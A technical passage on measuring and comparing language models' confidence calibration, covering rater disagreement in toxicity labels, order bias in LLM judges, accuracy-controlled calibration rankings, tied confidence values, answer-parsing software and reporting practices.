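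Rescaling the confidences removed most of the remaining differences between the models' scores. Wu and colleagues fitted an isotonic regression to a separate set of questions and applied it to the same five models' original answers. The models' scores had ranged from −3.86 to −0.66, and after rescaling they all fell between 0.00 and 0.03. Llama scored 0.024, but it would have scored 0.020 if it had stated its average accuracy, 0.194, as its confidence on every question. Rescaling corrected Llama's overconfidence, but its stated confidence evidently contained little information about which of its answers were right.

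## Rankings and errors on borderline items

Classifiers make more mistakes on borderline items than on clear ones. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) cites a 2021 result by Leonardelli and colleagues on tweets that five people labelled as offensive or not. Classifiers had an F1 of about 0.91 when all five agreed and 0.62 when they split three to two. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because the majority label of a divided tweet depends partly on which five people were asked.

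Confidence scores could help identify answers that need review. They catch many errors on items where the model is uncertain, but they tend to miss errors caused by a consistent bias. A model's confidence can also be high on items that people disagree about.

### Fourteen general models on 56 comments

Yadav asked 14 general models for the probability that each of 56 comments from Civil Comments was toxic. The labels on each comment ranged from nearly unanimous to evenly split, and about 33 comments had the majority label "toxic". The table shows some of the results, with each model's rank among the 14 in brackets. The last row shows a cheap commercial decision model that Yadav calls System One.

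| Model | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.905 (1) | 0.050 (1) | 0.133 (1) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.892 (2) | 0.132 (12) | 0.197 (11) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.879 (6) | 0.189 (14) | 0.236 (13=) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.869 (9) | 0.054 (2) | 0.153 (3=) |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.856 (10) | 0.067 (3) | 0.153 (3=) |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.840 (14) | 0.128 (11) | 0.203 (12) |
| System One | 0.829 | 0.155 | 0.162 |

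AUROC here measures how well a model ranks comments with the majority label "toxic" above those labelled "not toxic", so it depends only on the order of the model's probabilities. Claude Opus 5 had nearly the highest AUROC of any model, but its probabilities were further from the labels than those of most other models. GPT-5.5 had a slightly lower AUROC, but its probabilities were much closer to the labels. A platform with enough labelled comments could rescale Opus 5's probabilities, which would keep their order and probably bring them closer to the labels.

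The 14 models' ranking by AUROC has a correlation of about 0.27 with their ranking by ECE and 0.46 with their ranking by Brier score. The rankings differ much more than they did on the exam-style benchmarks, but 56 comments are too few to trust these differences. Ranking one toxic comment below all the harmless ones lowers AUROC by 0.03, more than the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. Their Brier scores differ by a total of about 2.5 points over the 56 comments, which three confident misses could explain. Yadav found that only GPT-5.6-sol had a significantly higher AUROC than System One.

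The ECE ranking also has the weakness that Baan and colleagues found in judging calibration by majority labels. If the raters' shares were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that reported every share exactly would have an ECE of 0.25, worse than all 14 models, but a Brier score of 0.083, better than all of them. None of the three measures shows whether a model is less sure when people disagree.

### Whether confidence follows rater disagreement

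Yadav tested that directly on System One, using 142,658 comments. Most came from a sample that deliberately included extra comments that 20% to 80% of raters had called "toxic", and the rest were sampled at random. Yadav measured disagreement by the entropy of the raters' votes and the model's uncertainty by how close its probability was to 0.5.

The two were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.04. For example, System One gave a probability of 0.96 to the comment "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters called toxic. It also gave 0.96 to a sarcastic comment that only 30% called toxic. Judged by the majority label, the first answer was right and the second was wrong. Repeating the question would not have helped, because the answers barely changed between repeats.

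What did help was asking more specific questions. Each request to System One contained ten yes/no questions, which cost about as much as one. The first asked whether the comment was toxic. Six asked about particular kinds of toxicity, and three asked about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person. For each of the six answers about kinds of toxicity, Yadav computed the entropy,

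H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for a probability of 0.5. The average of the six is the "decomposition-spread". The table works it out for two invented comments.

| Question | Plain insult | Contested comment |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic? (not used in the average) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Severely toxic? | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Obscene? | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Threat? | 0.02 | 0.02 |
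| Insult? | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Attack on identity? | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Sexually explicit? | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Average entropy** | **0.14** | **0.50** |

A high score means that the model is unsure about several of the specific questions, so the score's name is a little misleading. The answers for the plain insult are further apart, but its score is low because the model is sure of each one.

This measure had a correlation of +0.60 with rater disagreement. It ranked a comment from the most disputed quarter above a comment from the rest 75% of the time, compared with 46% for the model's ordinary uncertainty. The three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets did hardly better than chance (52%), while every set of three questions about kinds of toxicity scored above 52%.

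The method doesn't work everywhere. On 7,599 comments from a different hate-speech dataset, it was again close to chance, at 52%. On 435 comments that several systems scored, it raised System One only from 56% to 61% and lowered Google's Perspective from 75% to 68%. Perspective's own confidence already followed disagreement fairly well, though its training data included Civil Comments.

System One failed partly because it was poorly calibrated. When it gave a probability of 0.5, an average of only about 24% of raters had said "toxic". The comments with probabilities nearest 0.5 were therefore not the ones that divided raters most. Recalibrating the probabilities against the share of raters who said "toxic" might recover some of the missing signal without any extra questions.

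### Which comments to send to a person

A platform might want human review for comments that divide people or for comments on which an automatic decision is likely to do harm, and these are often different comments. Yadav assigned human review a loss of 0.5 and kept the harm weights from the start of the report, so a comment that a share s of raters call toxic has a loss of 5s if left up and 1 − s if removed. Review has a lower loss than both only when s is between 0.1 and 0.5, and it reduces the loss most at s = 1/6.

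In the running example, comments 3 and 4 are equally disputed, with toxic shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Removing comment 3 carries a loss of 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 for a review. Removing comment 4 carries a loss of 0.6, so a review reduces the loss by 0.1. Under these weights, reviewing an evenly split comment doesn't reduce the loss, even though such comments are the most disputed.

Yadav compared ways of choosing comments for review by their average penalty over different amounts of review. System One's ordinary uncertainty was the better of the two signals, with a penalty of 0.504. The sub-question measure scored 0.542, about the same as choosing at random (0.546), and perfect knowledge of the votes would have scored 0.417. The ordering held in 12 of 15 combinations of penalties. In the other three, a missed toxic comment was only twice as bad as a wrongful removal.

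Selecting comments by ordinary uncertainty worked partly by luck, because an answer of 0.5 corresponded to a true share of about 0.24, near the 1/6 at which review is most useful. When Yadav recalibrated the probabilities and then chose the comments closest to 0.5, the weighted error rose to 0.554, worse than random selection. Choosing by expected harm, the smaller of 5p and 1 − p, brought it back to 0.505. A platform with calibrated probabilities should use expected harm, since it adapts to other error weights and doesn't depend on miscalibration.

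### Errors on clear and uncertain items

Two models can make the same number of errors on different kinds of items. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (*Biases in the Blind Spot*, 2026) needed a model to check whether a written explanation cites a particular factor, such as an applicant's religion, as a reason for a decision. They tested eight candidates on 100 explanations. Two of the researchers had labelled these explanations and marked each judgment as "clearly" or "maybe". The table gives four of the results.

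| Model | Errors on 79 clear items | Errors on 21 uncertain items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 | 7 |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1-mini each made nine errors, but GPT-5.2 made fewer on the clear items and more on the uncertain ones. If uncertain items counted half, GPT-5.2 would have the better record, with 6 weighted errors against 6.5. This shows how weighting could break a tie, but it is no evidence of a difference between the models, because each column differs by a single item. (The same study gives both an accuracy of 90%, which would mean ten errors each.)

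Even the gap between GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. In the case most favourable to a real difference, Sonnet missed the same five uncertain items as GPT-4.1-mini plus five more, and a two-sided sign test would still give a p-value of 0.06. The figures do support the conclusion that uncertain items are harder for models in general. The models in the table had error rates of 4% to 10% on clear items and 24% to 48% on uncertain ones.

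"Uncertain" here describes the human annotators. Arcuschin and colleagues did not use the models' confidence, so their results can't show whether GPT-5.2 had low confidence on the six uncertain items it got wrong.

### Confidence on split grading decisions

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* has both kinds of information. Three experts made 2,100 judgments about whether a student had shown understanding of a point in high-school mathematics, and they split two to one on 213. Three small models made the same judgments and stated their confidence. In the table, AUROC is for correctness, and the accuracies are approximate, calculated from the published averages.

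| Model | Experts | Mean confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | unanimous | 0.909 | 0.95 | 0.876 | 0.051 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | split | 0.833 | 0.62 | 0.620 | 0.209 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | unanimous | 0.824 | 0.92 | 0.778 | 0.094 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | split | 0.769 | 0.59 | 0.595 | 0.180 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | unanimous | 0.994 | 0.93 | 0.720 | 0.066 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | split | 0.980 | 0.61 | 0.512 | 0.374 |

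The study measures how much each model's confidence fell on split decisions using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Cohen's d was 1.16 for Claude Haiku, 0.69 for GPT nano and 0.53 for Gemini Flash-Lite. Gemini's d is almost half of Haiku's, but its confidence fell by only 0.014, less than a fifth of Haiku's fall. Its d is large relative to this drop because Gemini's confidence hardly varied, which made the standard deviation small.

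No model's confidence fell enough on the split decisions to match its drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by roughly 0.32 in every model, while confidence fell by less than 0.08 even in Haiku, which had the largest drop. Confidence was also much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones within the split decisions, and Gemini's was close to useless. The labels explain some of this, since a different panel of three might have ruled the other way on many of these decisions.

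Low confidence was still a good guide to which decisions were hard. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 took over the 139 decisions on which Haiku's confidence was below 0.77. Haiku's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.21 on those decisions and 0.83 on the rest. Opus reached only 0.47 on the same 139, so they were hard for the larger model too. According to the study, surface features could explain part of the pattern. A long conversation, for example, might lower a model's confidence and slow down human graders without being ambiguous.

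### Confident answers that reverse with the order

Confidence is least useful when a bias affects every answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, showed four small open models pairs of passages, each in both orders, and asked which passage was more relevant to a search. The models had to pick one, and each pair had a correct answer because human assessors had given the two passages different grades.

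Swapping the order of the two passages reversed the models' preference on 24% to 45% of the pairs, depending on the model. The 24% is probably a misprint, because the other figures for that model imply about 30%. In about three-quarters of these reversals, the model assigned its choice a token probability above 0.95 in both orders, so a moderator who saw only one order would have no reason to doubt the answer.

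Comparing the two orders, as BayesJudge does, reveals when a model's choice depends on the order. If a model gives passage A a probability of 0.97 when it comes first and 0.04 when it comes second, the average is about 0.5, which fairly reflects how little the model can tell the passages apart. Choices that stayed the same in both orders were right 85% to 93% of the time. Average confidence in these choices was at least 0.97 when they were right and about 0.95 or more when they were wrong, so consistency was a much better guide to correctness than confidence was.

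These reversals became more common as the passages became more similar in quality, but they also occurred in nearly a third of the pairs that matched one of the best passages with an irrelevant one. A reversal is therefore a sign that the model can't rank the pair reliably, even though people might be able to. The models have only three to eight billion parameters, and stronger ones may reverse less often.

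### Moral dilemmas

Even when questions have no correct answer, researchers can test whether models and people are uncertain about the same things. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, gave 32 open models dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Each of nine sets of 1,000 scenarios isolated one consideration, such as the number of people, their age, or whether the car has to swerve. The researchers defined confidence as the squared difference between the probabilities a model assigned to the two options.

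People strongly prefer to save the larger group but are much more divided about whether a car should swerve or stay on course. Most models had similar confidence in both cases. Confidence differed more between models than between kinds of dilemma. Most Gemma models had high confidence on nearly everything, while Llama models tended to have lower confidence. Low confidence from a Llama model may therefore reflect this general tendency more than the difficulty of the dilemma.

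Kwon and colleagues then added randomness by switching off a random 10% of the models' attention weights (the numbers that determine how much each word influences the others). This moved the choices of 24 of the 32 models closer to average human preferences. They interpret the result as a benefit of reducing overconfidence, but their measurements point to a different explanation. The average uncertainty on each scenario did not change significantly, while the answers varied more between scenarios. The added randomness may have weakened a fixed preference for one option, such as always choosing "Case 1", without lowering the models' confidence in each answer.

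### When models agree and experts don't

Disagreement between models may also indicate that an item is borderline. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 models and three doctoral students applied the same written instructions to texts from 14 political-science studies. The models disagreed more with the students and with one another on the texts that divided the students. Clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement among the students and between students and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that disagreement between models can identify borderline texts for human review. The students were the researchers themselves, though they labelled the texts independently.

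Bar-exam essays from Thailand provide a counterexample. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from 0 to 10. Three answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules don't specify how serious that omission is. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

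On average over the three disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models gave at least 5, three gave between 4.5 and 5, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, at 2.3, came near the strict examiner. Even Nano gave one of these answers 5.5. Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for three leading models and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. Someone who used agreement between models as a measure of confidence would have had little indication that these three answers divided the examiners most.

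Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the models adopted the majority reading and missed the minority one. That may be right, but a single score per answer isn't enough to establish it. On two of the three disputed answers, the leading models gave 5.5 or 6, close to the examiners' average of about 5. A model could give such a score either because it favored the lenient reading or because it was uncertain between the two. Asking for a probability for each possible score would distinguish these cases. The evidence also comes from only three answers to one question and one strict examiner, so it shows that models can agree where experts disagree, but not how often they do.

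### Signals of ambiguity inside a model

A model's activations might contain information about ambiguity even if its answers don't express it. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) looked for this information using pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and the other rewritten to be clear. They recorded a model's activations for each sentence and subtracted the average for the clear sentences from the average for the ambiguous ones. The result is a direction in activation space that may correspond to ambiguity.

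To test it, they shifted the activations along this direction while asking the model whether a sentence was ambiguous. The shift had slightly more effect on ambiguous sentences, whereas a general push towards "yes" would affect all sentences equally.

They then used these directions in a fine-tuning method called DART, which trains the model on ordinary questions and penalises changes to its activations outside the ambiguity directions. The table gives the calibration error of Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, a set of open questions that often have more than one reading. The measure is a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins.

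| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 |
| Shifting activations, no training | 0.458 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for over 90% of the total improvement. The ambiguity directions helped a little more, and random directions did not, which suggests that the ambiguity directions contain useful information. Nikas and colleagues caution that this information may not be about ambiguity itself, since they did not separate ambiguity from difficulty or general uncertainty.

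Their sentence pairs also cover only one source of borderline cases, sentences with several possible meanings. "Where is the bank?" is ambiguous in this way, but people can disagree about whether an insult is toxic or harmless even when its meaning is clear. Testing whether the same directions respond to comments that divide raters would require a dataset with individual votes, such as Civil Comments.

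## When a changed ranking does not show a real difference

Some of the ranking changes in the last two sections came from a handful of items or from badly formatted replies. Differences in accuracy can also make one model look better calibrated than another. Suppose two models state a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.30, and their Brier scores are 0.13 and 0.33, entirely because of the difference in accuracy.

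### Controlling for accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, propose a framework called ACE (Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation) to remove this effect. It compares two models in three ways:

- Matched items: the evaluator keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so their accuracy on the remaining questions is equal.
- Reweighted outcomes: the evaluator keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy equals the other model's. In the example, each right answer from the better model would count 0.60/0.85, or 0.71, and each wrong one 0.40/0.15, or 2.67. Both models would then have an ECE of 0.30.
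- Shared candidate answers: both models rate the same pool of answers, which contains one answer from each of them.

Yang and colleagues applied ACE to eight pairs of open models. Three pairs consisted of a small and a larger model from the same family, and five consisted of the same model with more and with less reasoning. The five datasets had between 198 and 2,841 questions. FreshQA and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, while GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro test reasoning. They measured confidence using stated numbers, P(True) or agreement among ten samples.

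The table gives the ECE, in percentage points, of two Qwen2.5 models that stated their confidence on TriviaQA. The small model was right on 41% of the questions and the large one on 72%.

| Comparison | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 32.8 | 20.6 |
| Matched items | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| Reweighted outcomes | 32.8 | 40.0 |
| Shared candidate answers | 28.4 | 18.6 |

The large model looks better calibrated before any adjustment and when both models rate the same answers, but much worse after reweighting. On the matched items, the two models look almost equally well calibrated.

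There were 720 comparisons across all model pairs, datasets, confidence methods and controls, using both ECE and the Brier score. The control reversed the unadjusted order in 265 of them. When Yang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions at random, only 122 of these reversals held up in at least 95% of the samples. Reversals were generally much rarer when the two models' accuracies were within 10 points of each other.

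Yang and colleagues used only open models and have not tested whether the adjusted rankings predict which model is more useful for deciding when to abstain or send an answer to a human. A more serious problem is that the controls can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose one model has a confidence of 0.85 and is right 85% of the time, and another has a confidence of 0.60 and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the first to an accuracy of 60% raises its ECE to 0.25, while the second's stays at 0. Matching items can reverse this ranking. If the stronger model is right on every item the weaker one gets right, accuracy on the matched items is 80%, and the ECEs are 0.05 for the stronger model and 0.20 for the weaker.

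The same problem arises in forecasting. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes a shop that sells 1,234 units of an item in one day. Even an ideal forecast would tend to be lower, because very high sales often occur when demand happens to exceed expectations. An evaluator who groups days by sales will therefore mark good forecasts as too low and reward exaggerated ones. Tichy proposes grouping days by forecast instead. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) states more generally that evaluating only certain outcomes makes any proper score improper. ACE's reweighting has a similar effect. With the weights above, a model that is 85% sure of its answers would get its best Brier score by reporting 0.60.

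A reversal under ACE is good evidence that the unadjusted gap depended on accuracy, but it doesn't show that the other model is better calibrated. Comparing calibration between models of similar accuracy is safer.

A platform choosing a moderation model may also want one score that rewards both right answers and accurate confidence, since it benefits from both. In the opening example, anyone who relied on the stated confidence of 0.9 would be misled much more by the weaker model. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, treats overall performance as a separate purpose and advises against choosing a model on calibration alone.

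### Sparse confidence values

Rankings can also depend on how an evaluator handles ties. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative and state its confidence in each label. The model used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers were tied at 95%.

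They scored the confidences by the area under an accuracy-rejection curve, where a larger area is better. To draw the curve, an evaluator rejects the least confident answers first and plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. By convention, accuracy is 1 when no answers remain.

With so few values, the curve has large gaps. Rejecting 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. The next possible threshold rejected 39.7% and left an accuracy of 98.7%. Linear interpolation joins these points with a straight line, as if accuracy rose gradually between them. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at 97.9% until the next threshold.

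The choice can reverse a ranking even on five comments. Model C from the running example gives every answer a confidence of 0.98, so any confidence threshold either keeps all its answers or rejects them all. Suppose a new model, D, also gets four of the five right but gives each answer a different confidence, and its one wrong answer has the third-highest.

| Answers rejected | Accuracy of the rest, C | Accuracy of the rest, D |
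|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | – | 0.75 |
| 2 | – | 0.67 |
| 3 | – | 1.00 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 |
| 5 (by convention) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Area, linear** | **0.90** | **0.86** |
| **Area, stepwise** | **0.80** | **0.84** |

C ranks first under linear interpolation only because the line runs up to a point that exists by convention. Stepwise interpolation removes that advantage and puts D ahead, but D's lead isn't meaningful either, because confidence scores that rank the only error in the middle are no better than chance at identifying it.

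*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses a measure that avoids both problems. It divides the number of errors among the accepted answers by the total number of answers, and averages over every possible order within a tie. Accepting a random half of a tied group accepts half of its errors on average, so a straight line is correct for this measure. C and D both score 0.10.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found a larger reversal when they compared five ways of getting Qwen3-32B's confidence. The table gives each method's average area over four datasets, with its rank in brackets.

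| Method | Linear | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| One stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Two candidates with stated confidences | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Token probability | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Agreement among four samples can take only a few values, so it gained the most from linear interpolation. It also fell from first to last for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which token probabilities were unavailable. Linear interpolation could also distort a comparison between two models if one uses fewer confidence values than the other.

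Token probabilities can also make stated confidence scores more fine-grained. Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced each digit of the stated confidence with an average of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. This raised the number of distinct confidence values on the film reviews from 8 to 630, and they could then reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%.

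### How many errors a test needs

A model may also make too few errors on a test to show whether its confidence tracks correctness. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows a check from personality testing, where psychologists look for people who answered "true" to everything before they interpret the other results. The screen divides a model's answers into high and low confidence, then checks whether the model's confidence is nearly always high, nearly always low, or unrelated to correctness.

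A model fails for blanket confidence if it was confident in at least 95% of its errors and the 95% interval for that share lies entirely above 90%. Meeting both conditions takes 35 errors if the model was confident in all of them, and 139 if it was confident in 95% of them. A model with 95% accuracy would need about 700 questions to make 35 errors, so more accurate models need longer tests.

Cacioli applied the screen to 20 models that answered 452 two-option questions and chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Fifteen passed, four were indeterminate, and DeepSeek-R1 failed because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, which looks like confidence in every answer, right or wrong, but 24 errors are too few to confirm that. When Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models got their original verdict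 at least 90% of the time.

The verdict also depends on the cutoff for high confidence. In a second dataset, 33 models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU questions. With the cutoff at 50, 24 of them failed because nearly all their answers were above it. With the cutoff between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 passed. To pass, a model's confidence only has to separate right from wrong answers better than chance. Cacioli set several of the screen's rules after seeing these data, so the verdicts still need to be tested on new data.

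Results from one way of asking a model for its confidence also do not carry over to another. DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77, but its decisions to keep or withdraw answers were useless for filtering out wrong ones. Across the 20 models, results on the two formats had a correlation of −0.07.

### How uncertain ranks are

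Leaderboard ranks are uncertain even when models are scored on plain accuracy. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a snapshot of the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, with 173 entries. They randomly resampled the tasks 5,000 times and ranked the entries each time. Two entries tied for first place on the leaderboard with 79.2%, but each came first in only about 30% of the samples. The 80% intervals for their ranks ran from 1st to 6th. The top tier had 13 entries, whose intervals all included one common rank.

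The winner's score is also likely to be too high, because an entry needs some luck to come first among many close competitors. Xu and colleagues estimated the excess at 0.9 percentage points. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, 7 times by less than that amount. Halving the excess would take about four times as many tasks. The problem is common, since several models shared the top tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks Xu and colleagues examined.

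Xu and colleagues studied task scores, not confidence, but their method works for any score that is an average over items and has fixed limits, so it suits the Brier score but not an uncapped log score. ECE is not an average over items, so their correction for the winner's luck doesn't directly apply to it, though an evaluator can still recompute ECE in each sample to see how much the ranks change. The intervals account only for the choice of tasks, not for the different answers a model might give if run again.

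### Prompts, unreadable answers and defaults

Before any of these calculations, software has to turn a model's reply into an answer. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) examined this software in eight benchmarks that ask questions about images. One of them, MMAD, asks about defects in industrial products. A model might be asked whether a part is defective and reply "The object is a nail." MMAD's software picks the option spelled most like the reply, which here is "Yes", and marks the answer correct.

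Hasan and Lwowski rescored the saved replies of five open models to 1,670 MMAD questions, counting unreadable replies as wrong. Pixtral-12B's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 44.4% and Llama-3.2-11B's from 74.1% to 52.2%. The other three models always gave a clear option letter, so their scores did not change.

The stricter rule, which counts unreadable replies as wrong, is not fully fair either. Human readers checked 110 of these replies and found that the model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, although the closest-spelling rule marked 72% correct. But the stricter rule also marked the model wrong in the 17% of replies where it gave the right answer in words, such as "No."

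Changing only the fallback did not robustly change the order of the models, but changing how the software looks for an answer had a larger effect on ranks. ScienceQA's software accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." When Hasan and Lwowski accepted both forms and counted the remaining unreadable replies as wrong, Llama's accuracy rose from 44.8% to 74.3%, and it moved from last to fourth of the five models. The search method can also change the score of a model whose replies are all readable. A reasoning model scored 78.4% on MMAD when the software took the last option letter in each reply and 68.9% when it took the first.

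Software can also introduce false confidence values. In Cacioli's data, a program had recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find one, and these defaults made up 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 values. An earlier version of the same study reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more confident when it was wrong. Cacioli withdrew that result, which came from 71 refusals that the software had recorded as confident errors.

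The prompt can change a model's answers as well as its confidence. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, had MedGemma-27b-it sort images of bowel tissue into nine types. Asking for probabilities for all nine types, instead of only the three most likely, lowered its accuracy by 14.8 percentage points on one set of images and 13.4 on another.

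Removing the nine-type prompt's instruction not to comment, reason or name an answer raised accuracy by about 19 points, so the longer list of numbers was not to blame. When Sinhal and colleagues tested four models, two had the same accuracy, but one lost five to seven times as much of it as the other. The same prompt could therefore rank two equally good models differently.

Failed replies can also make a confidence method look better than it is. MedGemma gave no usable probabilities for about 8% of the images, usually because it returned nine zeros. All of the measurable benefit of using the nine probabilities to choose cases for human review came from sending those images first.

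### What to report

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) points out that a score depends on the test set, the decision threshold and the software as well as on the model. Readers can judge a confidence-based ranking only if they know these details. An evaluator should therefore publish:

1. The full prompt that asks for the answer and the confidence, and any calculation that turns the reply into a probability. Every model should get the same prompt, ideally with a second format as a check.
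2. The number of unreadable answers, refusals and default values for each model, with scores under at least two ways of handling them. This would have shown whether GLM-4.6 fell 16 places because of its formatting.
3. What the model had to predict (the majority label, the share of raters or a degree), how many raters labelled each item, and any corrections to the labels, since corrections can reverse an order.
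4. Accuracy beside a proper score, such as the Brier score or, on a graded scale, the ranked probability score. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends adding calibration error and a plot of how often each confidence occurs, which would also reveal sparse values.
5. The number of errors each model made, and intervals for its score and rank. To get the intervals, the evaluator can redraw the items at random, keeping all the models' answers to an item together.
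6. Separate results for clear and borderline items, using a definition of "borderline" chosen before seeing the models' answers.

Separate results for clear and borderline items matter because an overall ranking depends on how many borderline items the dataset contains. Suppose one model has a Brier score of 0.04 on clear items and 0.30 on borderline ones, and another has 0.06 and 0.22. If 10% of the items are borderline, the first model has the lower (better) overall score, 0.066 compared with 0.076. If half are borderline, the second does, with 0.14 compared with 0.17. The ranking reverses once borderline items exceed 20% of the dataset, even though neither model has changed.
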